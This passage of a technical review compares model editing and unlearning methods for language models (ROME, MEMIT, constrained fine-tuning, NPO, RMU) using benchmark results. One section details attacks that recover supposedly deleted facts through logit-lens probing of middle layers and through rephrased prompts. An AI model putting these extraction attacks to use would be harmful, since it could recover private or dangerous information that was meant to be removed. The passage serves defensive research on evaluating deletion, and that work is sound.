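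The two are closer than they look. ROME's derivation assumes that W already fits the existing keys and values as well as any matrix can. Any change Δ then adds exactly ‖ΔK‖² to the error, so ROME in effect solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k_* = v_* - W k_*$$

If text used every direction equally, ‖ΔK‖² would be proportional to the squared L2 size of the weight change, one of the quantities that Zhu and colleagues capped. ROME also keeps the weight change small, but it counts changes in heavily used directions as larger. The limit weighted by Fisher information had the same purpose, though it did no better than a plain cap in 2020. That limit assumes that the model sits at a minimum, and ROME similarly assumes that W is the best fit to a list of keys and values, although nobody trained it to be.

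A cap ensures that no weight moves by more than δ, but the model may not learn the new answer. ROME makes the layer return exactly v\* for the key k\*, without limiting the damage elsewhere. Its constraint is also limited as a way to delete information, because it covers only one layer's output for one averaged key. A different phrasing can produce a somewhat different key, and the other layers keep whatever they held about Pierre Curie.

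### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME adds one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to change thousands at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, which combines preserving old pairs with memorising new ones. ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT adds up the squared errors on old and new pairs and minimises the total. For one layer, the resulting change is

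$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of K₁ are the new keys. Each column of R is the difference between the value the layer should return for a new key and the value it returns now. C₀ is λ times the average covariance of ordinary keys, and Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. λ determines how much weight the old pairs get relative to the new ones, so MEMIT protects existing knowledge with a penalty rather than a limit.

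In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the earlier C, MEMIT would move the layer's output for k\* only 50% of the way to the new value. With C₀ ten times larger, MEMIT would move the output 9% of the way. Meng and colleagues saw the same trade-off in GPT-J, where raising λ preserved more of the original behaviour but the model learned fewer of the new facts.

MEMIT also divides the work among layers. Causal tracing suggested that six layers of GPT-J, the fourth to the ninth, help recall facts. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the vector that the last of these layers should output, much as ROME finds v\*. It then edits the first layer to supply a sixth of the difference between this vector and the current output, and runs the model again because the edit changes what the later layers receive. The second layer supplies a fifth of the remaining difference, the third a quarter, and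 so on, until the last supplies the rest.

Meng and colleagues took the idea of spreading the change across layers from Zhu and colleagues' finding that smaller weight changes are more robust. Their implementation also has a norm constraint, which in GPT-J keeps the adjustment to the vector at the last edited layer shorter than three-quarters of the vector's original length.

### The first comparison with ROME

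The ROME paper uses constrained fine-tuning as one of its baselines and labels it FT+L, which other papers often write as FT-L. It tests the methods on zsRE, one of the two datasets from 2020, and on a new dataset called CounterFact.

On zsRE, the cap seemed to make no difference to the damage. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of unrelated questions correctly before any edit, 23.2% after unconstrained fine-tuning of one layer and 23.4% after FT+L. The researchers suspected that the test was missing damage, because it draws unrelated questions at random and damage is most likely among similar subjects.

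CounterFact tests whether an edit also changes the model's answers about those similar subjects. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true answer with a false one to replace it, such as a new city for the Eiffel Tower. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score is the same share on rephrased prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about other subjects with the same true answer, such as the Louvre, for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one.

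| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning, no cap | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| FT+L | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning, no cap | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| FT+L | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
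| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

FT+L protected other facts well. Its neighbourhood score matched ROME's on GPT-J and was five points lower on GPT-2 XL. But after more than half of the rephrased prompts, the model still didn't prefer the new answer to the true one. This would be a serious failure for deletion, since anyone could recover the answer by rephrasing the question.

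FT+L changed only the second feed-forward matrix of the first layer. It capped the change to each weight at 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL and 0.00005 for GPT-J, both smaller than the caps of 0.001 to 0.004 that Zhu and colleagues tried on the pretrained BERT-Base. The researchers chose the layer and cap by testing three caps across the layers on 50 facts. The step size was 0.0005 for both models, and Adam's first step moves most weights by roughly the step size, so the cap set the size of the change almost from the start. In GPT-J, a single step moved most weights about ten times as far as the cap allowed, and the projection pulled them back.

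Differences in training data may explain part of the gap on rephrased prompts. FT+L trained on one prompt per fact, while ROME optimised v\* with various random texts before the prompt. CounterFact's rephrasings also begin with an irrelevant sentence, so they resemble the prompts used to optimise ROME. But fine-tuning without a cap used the same single prompt as FT+L and scored 87.9% and 96.6% on rephrasings. The small cap probably kept the new answer tied to the exact wording, although the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the uncapped version trained a different layer. Later studies dispute whether this baseline was fair.

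Text generated by the edited models showed a similar pattern. After the Pierre Curie edit with FT+L, GPT-2 XL described him as working on vaccines in one passage and as the discoverer of radium in another. An FT+L edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland also led the model to describe it as a university campus, an error the scores did not capture. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME and FT+L for 50 edited facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found FT+L's somewhat more fluent.

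ROME's scores count an edit as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one, so high scores do not show that the old answer is gone. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 on rephrased ones. With either gap, the old answer could still be the second most likely, which is enough for an attacker who may make several guesses.

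### How the baseline travelled

When Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT, they did not cap the weight changes in their fine-tuning baseline. They used weight decay instead, which penalises large weights. They noted that the right strength depends on the number of edits, because more edits need a larger change. With 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, this baseline scored 99.4% on efficacy, 77.0% on rephrasings and 46.9% on neighbouring subjects, and the model could no longer write coherent text. MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on the same measures, and the model's writing stayed fluent. ROME, which made the edits one after another, scored about 50% on each measure.

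These results are strong evidence that MEMIT handles large batches better than ROME or penalised fine-tuning. They provide little evidence about norm-constrained fine-tuning, which was not in the comparison. MEMIT's advantage also depends on making the edits together. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the neighbourhood score fell steadily as edits accumulated.

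Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, kept the layer and cap of the original FT+L on GPT-2 XL. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. After 200 edits, the average perplexity on other facts had changed by less than 4 with FT+L and by more than 190 with ROME. Yet with many edits both methods left the model repeating words instead of writing sentences, so a small change in the loss on known facts did not guarantee that the model still worked.

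*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still includes constrained fine-tuning among the standard editing methods. It also cites evidence that edits that succeed on the edited prompt can do worse on natural questions or when the model answers freely. CounterFact's efficacy score would not detect this because it only compares the probabilities of two given answers.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

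ROME and MEMIT both edit layers selected by causal tracing, on the reasoning that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, tracing each fact and then editing it separately at nine different layers. Many of the facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that MEMIT edits, for example in layers 16 to 20.

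Their main measure was the rewrite score, the change in the target answer's probability as a share of the largest possible change. Raising a new answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 50%, because the most it could gain is 0.8. They then asked how much of the variation in this score they could predict from the choice of layer alone, and how much more they could predict by adding the strength of the tracing effect at that layer.

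For ROME, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite.

The 94.7% is less striking than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation probably came from failures at that one layer, which left little for the tracing effect to explain.

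Hase and colleagues also set a task they called fact erasure, in which the method has to minimise the probability of the true answer. They used the 489 facts whose answers had a probability of at least 0.02 to begin with. They ran ROME on one layer, MEMIT on five, and constrained fine-tuning with an L-infinity cap on one and on five. The table gives the share of variance in the rewrite score that each factor explained:

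| Task and method | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, constrained fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% |
| Replacement, constrained fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5% | 5.5% | 77.7% |
| Replacement, ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Replacement, MEMIT | 67.7% | 2.4% | 67.8% |
| Erasure, constrained fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 2.8% | 64.6% |
| Erasure, constrained fine-tuning, five layers | 69.8% | 2.5% | 70.0% |
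| Erasure, ROME | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Erasure, MEMIT | 92.5% | 1.9% | 92.5% |

The rows for erasure by constrained fine-tuning are better evidence than the headline result, because the choice of layer left about a third of the variance unexplained and the tracing effect could have accounted for some of it. Including the tracing effect raised the explained variance by only 0.3 percentage points when one layer was fine-tuned and 0.2 when five were. The finding also held for replacement with ROME in the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where it should have been clearest which layers to edit.

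These percentages suggest that someone who wants to confine a deletion to one layer should choose the layer by trying several and measuring the results, not by tracing the fact. They do not rank the methods by how well they erase. Trying several layers is also of limited use for constrained fine-tuning, where the choice of layer explained only 4.6% of the variance in how far one-layer erasure carried over to rephrased prompts, and about 1% of the variance in its effect on neighbouring subjects. For ROME, the figures were 53.7% and 4%.

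Erasing a fact also required smaller weight changes than replacing it. With one layer, Hase and colleagues settled on a cap of 0.0001 for replacing a fact and 0.00001, the smallest value they tried, for erasing one. This makes sense because there are far more ways to make one answer unlikely than to make a particular other answer likely.

Edits work even at layers that do not seem to hold the fact, and Hase and colleagues proposed that this is because a change in one layer can override information from others. Each layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit to layer 6 could outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute. They did not test this hypothesis, and their experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

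If the hypothesis is right, a deletion confined to one layer can push the answer's probability close to zero, and so get a nearly perfect rewrite score, without changing the weights that supplied the answer. The rewrite score cannot detect this because it measures only the model's final output.

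## The first test of both methods against extraction (late 2023)

In September 2023, Patil and colleagues tested whether a deleted answer survives in a model's earlier layers or under another phrasing, which the rewrite score doesn't measure. They deleted facts with ROME and MEMIT, then tried to extract the answers. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with constrained fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually leaked more answers than editing and did more damage, but their fine-tuning setup may explain part of the gap, and editing also leaked a lot.

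### An attacker with B guesses

Suppose the deleted fact is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. An attacker who knows the question draws B candidate answers from the model, and the attack succeeds if "Spain" is among them. Over N deleted facts, attack success at budget B is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \in C_i\,]$$

Here yᵢ is the deleted answer to question i and Cᵢ is the set of B candidates. The term in the sum is 1 if the set contains the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Most of the experiments used B = 20.

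Patil and colleagues give three situations in which it makes sense to count an attack as successful even though the attacker can't tell which candidate is right. The attacker may be able to check each candidate, as when guessing a password. Someone who wants to harass a person can email every address on the list. And a person who asked a company to delete their work address would hardly be satisfied if the model still reliably produced it among a few others.

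These arguments work best for answers that are hard to guess, but many of the test facts are easy to guess. CounterFact has about 60 different answers per relation on average, so 20 guesses can cover much of the plausible range. A model can guess "Spain" from the word "Madrid" even if it has never read about the university. Patil and colleagues did not compare their results with a model trained without the facts, so some of the successful attacks may reflect good guesses rather than facts the model still stored. This makes the absolute success rates hard to interpret, but it affects comparisons between methods less because all of them were tested on the same questions.

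A model that had lost all its knowledge would resist every attack, so the experiments also measured damage. After each deletion, the researchers tested the model on 100 other facts from the same dataset (the random accuracy drop) and on prompts that shared the deleted fact's relation and answer (the neighbourhood accuracy drop). In principle, they wanted to minimise

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B + \lambda \cdot \text{Damage}$$

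but the right λ depends on the use. Someone removing instructions for a weapon would accept more damage than someone removing an old phone number. They therefore reported attack success and damage separately.

The main experiments used GPT-J and 587 CounterFact facts, which the researchers deleted one at a time. They kept only facts already present in GPT-J, with one-token answers that had an initial probability of at least 0.02. Home addresses and phone numbers usually take several tokens, so the results may not apply directly to them.

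### Three ways to recover an answer

Two of the attacks require access to the model's weights. Both use the logit lens, a technique that the writer nostalgebraist described in 2020. After its last layer, a transformer multiplies its current vector by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the vector h at an earlier layer ℓ:

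$$D^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}(E\,h^{(\ell)})$$

E is the output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result shows roughly which tokens would be most likely if the model stopped at that layer. Patil and colleagues often found a deleted answer among the likely tokens in the middle layers, even though it was no longer among them in the last layer.

In the head projection attack, the attacker collects the most probable tokens at several middle layers. On GPT-J, this gave 20 candidates, four from each of five layers. In the probability delta attack, the attacker collects the tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next. If "Spain" becomes much more likely at one layer and then disappears, the jump can reveal the answer.

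The input rephrasing attack requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. A separate model rewrites the question, for example as "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of", and the attacker samples several replies to each version. Four versions with five replies each give 20 candidate answers.

### Six objectives for deletion

An objective defines what a change to the weights should achieve. Patil and colleagues tried six.

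Fact erasure, taken from Hase and colleagues, minimises the probability of the true answer. The empty response objective maximises the probability of a fixed reply that contains no information. The researchers tried "I don't know" and the word "dummy", and used "dummy" in the main experiments because fewer answers leaked. With ROME, the head projection attack recovered 36.84% of answers after training on "dummy" and 54.89% after training on "I don't know". Error injection teaches the model a false answer, as in ordinary model editing. The researchers included it only for comparison, since wrong answers to sensitive questions are undesirable.

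The other three objectives are defences against particular attacks. The head projection objective pushes the answer out of the k most probable tokens at a chosen set of layers L, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\max\left(0,\ D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(\ell)}_{k} + m\right)$$

The first D in the bracket is the answer's probability at layer ℓ, and the second is the probability of the k-th most likely token. The loss at a layer reaches zero once the answer is less likely than that token by a margin m.

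The maximum entropy objective tries to make the probabilities at each chosen layer as even as possible. It maximises

$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{y} D^{(\ell)}_{y}\log D^{(\ell)}_{y}$$

where the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If all tokens were equally likely at a layer, the logit lens would show nothing about the answer there.

The input rephrasing objective applies fact erasure to the original prompt and five rephrasings of it at the same time.

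The rewrite score has a different meaning for different objectives. For the empty response and error injection, it measures how far the probability of the new reply rose. For the other four, it measures the share of the true answer's probability that the deletion removed:

$$1 - \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

A high score does not rule out extraction. If an answer starts with a probability of 0.5 and the score is 95.89%, its probability falls to about 0.02. GPT-J's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so a token with a probability of 0.02 could easily be in the top 20.

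### Results on GPT-J

Constrained fine-tuning used Adam with an L-infinity cap on the layer 6 feed-forward matrix that ROME also edits. MEMIT edited layers 5 to 7. The table gives attack success with 20 candidates, accuracy drops in percentage points and the rewrite score.

| Objective and method | Head projection attack | Probability delta attack | Rephrasing attack | Random drop | Neighbourhood drop | Rewrite score |
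|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact erasure, constrained fine-tuning | 47.53% | 93.02% | 29.09% | 4.27 | 27.02 | 95.89% |
| Fact erasure, ROME | 22.15% | 25.38% | 22.83% | 0.72 | 8.74 | 99.69% |
| Fact erasure, MEMIT | 39.18% | 46.17% | 34.07% | 0.26 | 3.29 | 98.68% |
| Empty response, constrained fine-tuning | 78.94% | 80.70% | 61.69% | 0.70 | 5.57 | 97.51% |
| Empty response, ROME | 36.84% | 37.65% | 29.02% | 0.54 | 3.76 | 99.58% |
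| Empty response, MEMIT | 67.09% | 72.60% | 49.31% | 0.22 | 1.03 | 87.54% |
| Input rephrasing, constrained fine-tuning | 46.85% | 58.77% | 13.12% | 4.25 | 26.95 | 95.90% |
| Input rephrasing, ROME | 56.39% | 60.65% | 29.30% | 0.69 | 6.17 | 98.88% |
| Input rephrasing, MEMIT | 56.03% | 61.50% | 41.91% | 0.20 | 3.49 | 91.56% |

With fact erasure, ROME beat constrained fine-tuning on every measure. The gap was widest under the probability delta attack, which recovered 546 of the 587 answers after fine-tuning and 149 after ROME. MEMIT also leaked fewer answers than fine-tuning under the two attacks that use the weights, but it leaked five points more under rephrasing.

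Deleting one fact lowered accuracy on neighbouring prompts by an average of 27 points, which is a lot of damage. For example, removing "Spain" as the location of one university would, on average, lower the model's accuracy by that much on similar prompts whose answer is also "Spain". The paper does not give the starting accuracy on those prompts. GPT-J correctly answered 34% of the CounterFact prompts that have one-token answers. If its starting accuracy on the neighbouring prompts was close to that, it lost most of its accuracy on them.

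Fine-tuning with the empty response objective did much less damage, but the attacks could still extract most answers. With the same objective, ROME leaked less than half as many answers under each attack and also did less damage. So for both of these objectives, fine-tuning had no advantage over ROME to make up for its leaks.

Under the input rephrasing objective, every attack succeeded less often against constrained fine-tuning than against the other two methods. The difference was only two points for the probability delta attack but large for the rephrasing attack, which recovered 13.12% of answers after constrained fine-tuning. However, constrained fine-tuning also caused a neighbourhood drop of 26.95 points.

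Whether this is a good trade depends on λ. A developer who keeps the weights private worries only about rephrasing. For that developer, fine-tuning with the rephrasing objective lowers attack success by 9.7 points compared with ROME and fact erasure, but raises the neighbourhood drop by 18.2 points. It is the better choice only if a point of neighbourhood accuracy matters less than about half as much as a point of attack success. That could be true for dangerous knowledge, but probably not for routine privacy requests.

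The extra prompts seem to have helped fine-tuning. Compared with fact erasure on the original prompt alone, they cut the success of the rephrasing attack from 29.09% to 13.12% with almost exactly the same damage. Adding them to ROME and MEMIT made the attack more successful. Patil and colleagues concluded that this defence works only if the edit is aggressive enough to do heavy damage or the attacker uses the same rephrasings that the defence trained on.

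The two fine-tuning rows complicate that conclusion, because the damage was equally heavy in both and only the number of prompts differed. More prompts may help fine-tuning because it can adjust all 67 million weights in the matrix to suit six prompts at once. ROME writes a single value for a single averaged key, however many prompts it uses to choose that value. This explanation is an inference, and the benefit of more prompts did not appear when the researchers fine-tuned a second model, GPT-2 XL.

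### Two objectives that left the model unchanged

The head projection and maximum entropy objectives appear to have failed completely with constrained fine-tuning:

| Objective | Head projection attack | Probability delta attack | Rephrasing attack | Random drop | Neighbourhood drop | Rewrite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head projection | 99.15% | 96.76% | 75.81% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17% |
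| Maximum entropy | 99.32% | 96.93% | 75.81% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00% |

A rewrite score near zero means the true answer kept its original probability, so the training deleted nothing. These rows therefore don't show how well either objective would protect a fine-tuned model if the optimisation worked. With ROME, both objectives reached a rewrite score of 99.73%.

Patil and colleagues do not explain the failure. A tight cap probably did not cause it, because fact erasure changed the model a great deal, apparently under the same cap. A rule that stops training early may have caused it instead. The FT+L baseline, from which later experiments borrowed many settings, stopped once its loss fell to 0.03. Maximising entropy by gradient descent means minimising negative entropy, which is never above zero, so a similar rule would end training before the first step. The scores of exactly 0.00 fit this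 explanation.

The same stopping rule could have affected the head projection objective, which averages its loss over 15 layers in GPT-J. Ignoring the margin m, if the answer's probability exceeded that of the k-th token by 0.2 at two layers and did not exceed it at the others, the average loss would be 0.027. Training would stop with the answer still among the top k tokens at those two layers. This too is an inference, since the paper does not mention a stopping rule.

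In the failed runs, the attacks recovered about 99%, 97% and 76% of the answers, which gives an estimate of how well they work when nothing has been deleted. Compared with those rates, fact erasure with constrained fine-tuning reduced the success of the probability delta attack by only four points and that of the rephrasing attack by 47 points.

It is less clear why the two attacks on the middle layers gave such different results for fact erasure (47.53% for head projection and 93.02% for probability delta). The training may have lowered the answer's probability in the layers that the head projection attack used, without removing its rise in other layers. The probability delta attack covered ten layers, so it had more chances to detect that rise. Fine-tuning only on the final output does not penalize the rise as long as later layers cancel it.

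### How fair was the comparison?

Patil and colleagues fine-tuned the matrix that had been chosen for ROME and did not test others. In earlier experiments, the best layer to fine-tune varied with the model's previous training and the number of facts, so fine-tuning might have worked better on a layer chosen for it.

The cap on weight change was probably also poorly suited to fact erasure. In *Information Deletion Attacks and Defenses*, the guide to their code, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) list a cap of 0.0001 among the settings common to all attacks and objectives. If the guide describes the published runs, fact erasure used a cap ten times looser than the one Hase and colleagues had chosen for that task in the same layer. This could explain much of the 27-point neighbourhood drop. The empty response, which resembles replacement, did far less damage, apparently under the same cap.

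A tighter cap would probably reduce the damage, but it could also make the answers easier to extract, because the model could change less. The paper reports only one point on this trade-off for each objective. A fair comparison of fine-tuning and ROME would test several caps and compare the two methods at equal levels of damage.

Some of ROME's lead may also come from the random texts it puts before the prompt and from the loss term it uses to preserve the model's general description of the subject. Fine-tuning could use both.

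The comparison here leaves out the fine-tuning results for error injection on GPT-J because they are unreliable. Four of the six figures (56.29, 2.86, 15.50 and 75.11), covering the rephrasing attack, both accuracy drops and the rewrite score, are identical to those for ROME with error injection on a different model, Llama-2 7B. This is probably a copying error. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2024 contains the same figures.

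### A closer match on GPT-2 XL

The conference version also reports results for constrained fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL, again with CounterFact. They are more informative about extraction because fine-tuning and ROME did similar damage to neighbouring facts.

| Objective and method | Head projection attack | Probability delta attack | Rephrasing attack | Random drop | Neighbourhood drop | Rewrite score |
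|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact erasure, constrained fine-tuning | 93.43% | 96.14% | 50.43% | 2.49 | 3.26 | 96.46% |
| Fact erasure, ROME | 35.57% | 40.86% | 6.14% | 1.14 | 3.09 | 97.32% |
| Fact erasure, MEMIT | 55.57% | 41.71% | 17.71% | 0.57 | 1.53 | 98.16% |
| Empty response, constrained fine-tuning | 99.57% | 99.86% | 59.14% | 2.49 | 1.51 | 99.73% |
| Empty response, ROME | 28.14% | 34.29% | 5.57% | 1.31 | 1.46 | 99.73% |
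| Empty response, MEMIT | 87.00% | 89.71% | 50.43% | 0.38 | 0.54 | 99.95% |
| Input rephrasing, constrained fine-tuning | 94.00% | 96.29% | 52.71% | 2.47 | 2.63 | 97.02% |
| Input rephrasing, ROME | 34.57% | 72.14% | 27.43% | 0.98 | 1.59 | 98.78% |
| Input rephrasing, MEMIT | 61.43% | 64.86% | 32.29% | 0.91 | 2.90 | 97.59% |

With the empty response, fine-tuning and ROME had the same rewrite score and nearly the same neighbourhood drop, but the head projection attack recovered 99.57% of the answers after fine-tuning and 28.14% after ROME. With fact erasure, the two methods again did similar damage to neighbouring facts, but the rephrasing attack was about eight times as successful after fine-tuning as after ROME.

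On GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning did little harm to neighbouring facts but left nearly all the answers extractable. This is the paper's best evidence that ROME hides answers better for a given amount of damage. It also weakens the objection that fine-tuning did worse than ROME on GPT-J only because a loose cap let it do so much harm.

The cap may still have been too tight for GPT-2 XL. Earlier studies used caps ten times larger on GPT-2 XL than on GPT-J, and Hase and colleagues used 0.001 when replacing facts in one layer of GPT-2 XL. If Patil and colleagues kept 0.0001 for both models, the cap was probably loose for erasing facts in GPT-J and tight for GPT-2 XL. That would fit the heavy damage in GPT-J and the heavy leakage from GPT-2 XL. A cap between 0.0001 and 0.001 might have reduced leakage from GPT-2 XL without doing much more damage.

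MEMIT's results show why editing should not be treated as one method. With the empty response on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT leaked almost as many answers as fine-tuning, despite a rewrite score of 99.95%. It generally leaked more than ROME but did less damage. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it easier to attack, but note that MEMIT may simply have applied weaker edits. The same uncertainty applies to the comparison with fine-tuning.

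### Editing did not delete the facts either

Even after GPT-J was trained with ROME to give the empty response, attackers with 20 guesses recovered up to 38% of the answers from the middle layers and 29% by rephrasing the question. With a single guess, the probability delta attack succeeded 18% of the time. Patil and colleagues also tested ROME and MEMIT on 454 facts from zsRE. There, the head projection attack recovered 89% of the answers after MEMIT was used with the empty response.

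Error injection sometimes did even worse. On CounterFact, after ROME had edited GPT-J to give false answers, both attacks on the middle layers recovered more than 99% of the original answers, about the same as without any deletion. Teaching a model a new answer evidently doesn't always remove the old one from the earlier stages of its calculation.

The maximum entropy objective gave the best protection against attacks on the middle layers. With ROME on GPT-J, it cut the success rate of the head projection attack to 1.70% and of the probability delta attack to 2.39%, with a neighbourhood drop of 6.27 points. Both rates were much lower than with fact erasure, and the neighbourhood drop was slightly smaller. The rates may even be lower than those of a model that never learned the facts, which would mean that the objective suppresses answers rather than restoring ignorance.

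Rephrasing still recovered 27.94% of the answers after the same deletion. The objective flattened the probabilities for the original prompt, but a different wording produced different vectors, and the model could often still answer. The gap was wider on Llama-2 7B, where the two attacks on the middle layers succeeded less than 5% of the time and rephrasing succeeded 52.86% of the time. The neighbourhood drop on that model was 17 points.

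Defending against one attack on the middle layers did not always protect against another. With ROME on GPT-J, the head projection objective cut the success rate of the attack it was designed for to 4.43%, but the probability delta attack still recovered 20.27% of the answers. On GPT-2 XL, the maximum entropy objective left a similar gap, with rates of 6.29% and 41.43%. Patil and colleagues concluded that no single defence works against all the attacks, which means that an attacker who knows which attack a developer tested can try a different one.

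The experiments also removed only one fact at a time, whereas a real request may cover hundreds. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) reused the "dummy" target with ROME to remove a tenth of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2 7B. The edited model's answers about those authors were statistically close to those of a model that had never seen them, but it scored only 0.153 on everything it should have retained, while the other model scored 0.614.

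## Limits on what the model does (2023 to 2026)

A cap on weight change protects a model's other knowledge only indirectly. Most unlearning researchers have instead left the weights unconstrained and measured the model's outputs on a retain set during training. At first they added this measure to the loss as a penalty. From 2025 some set a limit on it, much like the cap on added loss that Zhu and colleagues considered ideal in 2020 but thought would take too much computation to check.

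### Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point

Many of these methods build on gradient ascent, which minimises the negative of L(F; θ), the average loss on the forget set:

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = -L(F;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given prompt x, and 𝔼 is an average. The original training lowered the loss on these examples, so raising it should roughly undo what the model learned from them.

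This objective has no lower limit, and the push on an answer grows as the answer becomes less likely. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If p is the answer's probability, the gradient of log p with respect to the answer's logit is 1 − p. When the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9, each step pushes its logit down with a strength of 0.1. Once the probability is 0.01, the strength is 0.99, and it stays near 1 for as long as training continues. Training therefore pushes hardest on answers that the model has already stopped giving, and this also changes other facts that depend on the same weights.

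Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the weights by a distance proportional to the number of steps. They also used it to remove two of TOFU's 200 invented authors from Llama-2 7B. At the sixth step, the model came closest to one that had never seen those authors, and then it got drastically worse. Stopping early would help, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

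### Two penalties on changed outputs

Maini and colleagues tested two ways to protect the rest of the model. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set R:

$$-L(F;\theta) + L(R;\theta)$$

KL minimisation adds a term that holds the model's outputs on retained text near those of the original model:

$$-L(F;\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

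The KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they are the same. If the original model gives "London" a probability of 0.8 and everything else 0.2, a new model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.09 from the original, and one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 has a divergence of 1.36.

Gradient difference keeps training the model on the correct answers to retained questions, so its accuracy on them can improve. The KL term preserves the original model's errors and uncertainty along with its knowledge. For both methods, Maini and colleagues drew only one retained example for each forget example, so that the amount of computation would depend on the size of the forget set.

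Retain data helped, but all four methods tested still lowered the model's general performance, often by a lot, and some models began to produce gibberish after two passes through the forget set. A Llama-2 7B model trained with the KL term ended its answer to a question about the plans of an invented author, Raven Marais, by repeating the word "running".

These penalties are still in use. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applies both, giving the forgetting and KL terms equal weight.

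### NPO and RMU

Zhang and colleagues proposed NPO (negative preference optimization) to slow gradient ascent down. It minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient for each example is the gradient ascent one multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\theta_0}^{\beta}}$$

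This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model. With β = 1, it is 0.18 when the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value and 0.02 at a hundredth. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.89 and 0.77 at the same two points, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In the same simple classifier, the distance moved under NPO keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

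*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that the size of NPO's update depends on the probability the original model gave each answer, so it can vary with the answer's length. For example, if each token of a ten-token answer becomes 20% less likely, the probability of the whole answer falls to about a tenth of what it was. With β = 1, NPO would then nearly stop lowering that probability, although the model might still produce the answer.

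RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) steers a chosen layer's output vectors towards a random target on text from the forget set, so that later layers receive nothing useful. Like NPO with a retain loss, it relies on a penalty, in this case a second loss term that penalises changes to the vectors for retained text. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as widely used.

### How TOFU and MUSE score a deletion

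TOFU summarises what a model has kept in a single number, model utility. It draws on three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, and takes three measurements on each:

- the probability of the correct answer;
- ROUGE, which here is roughly the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduces in order;
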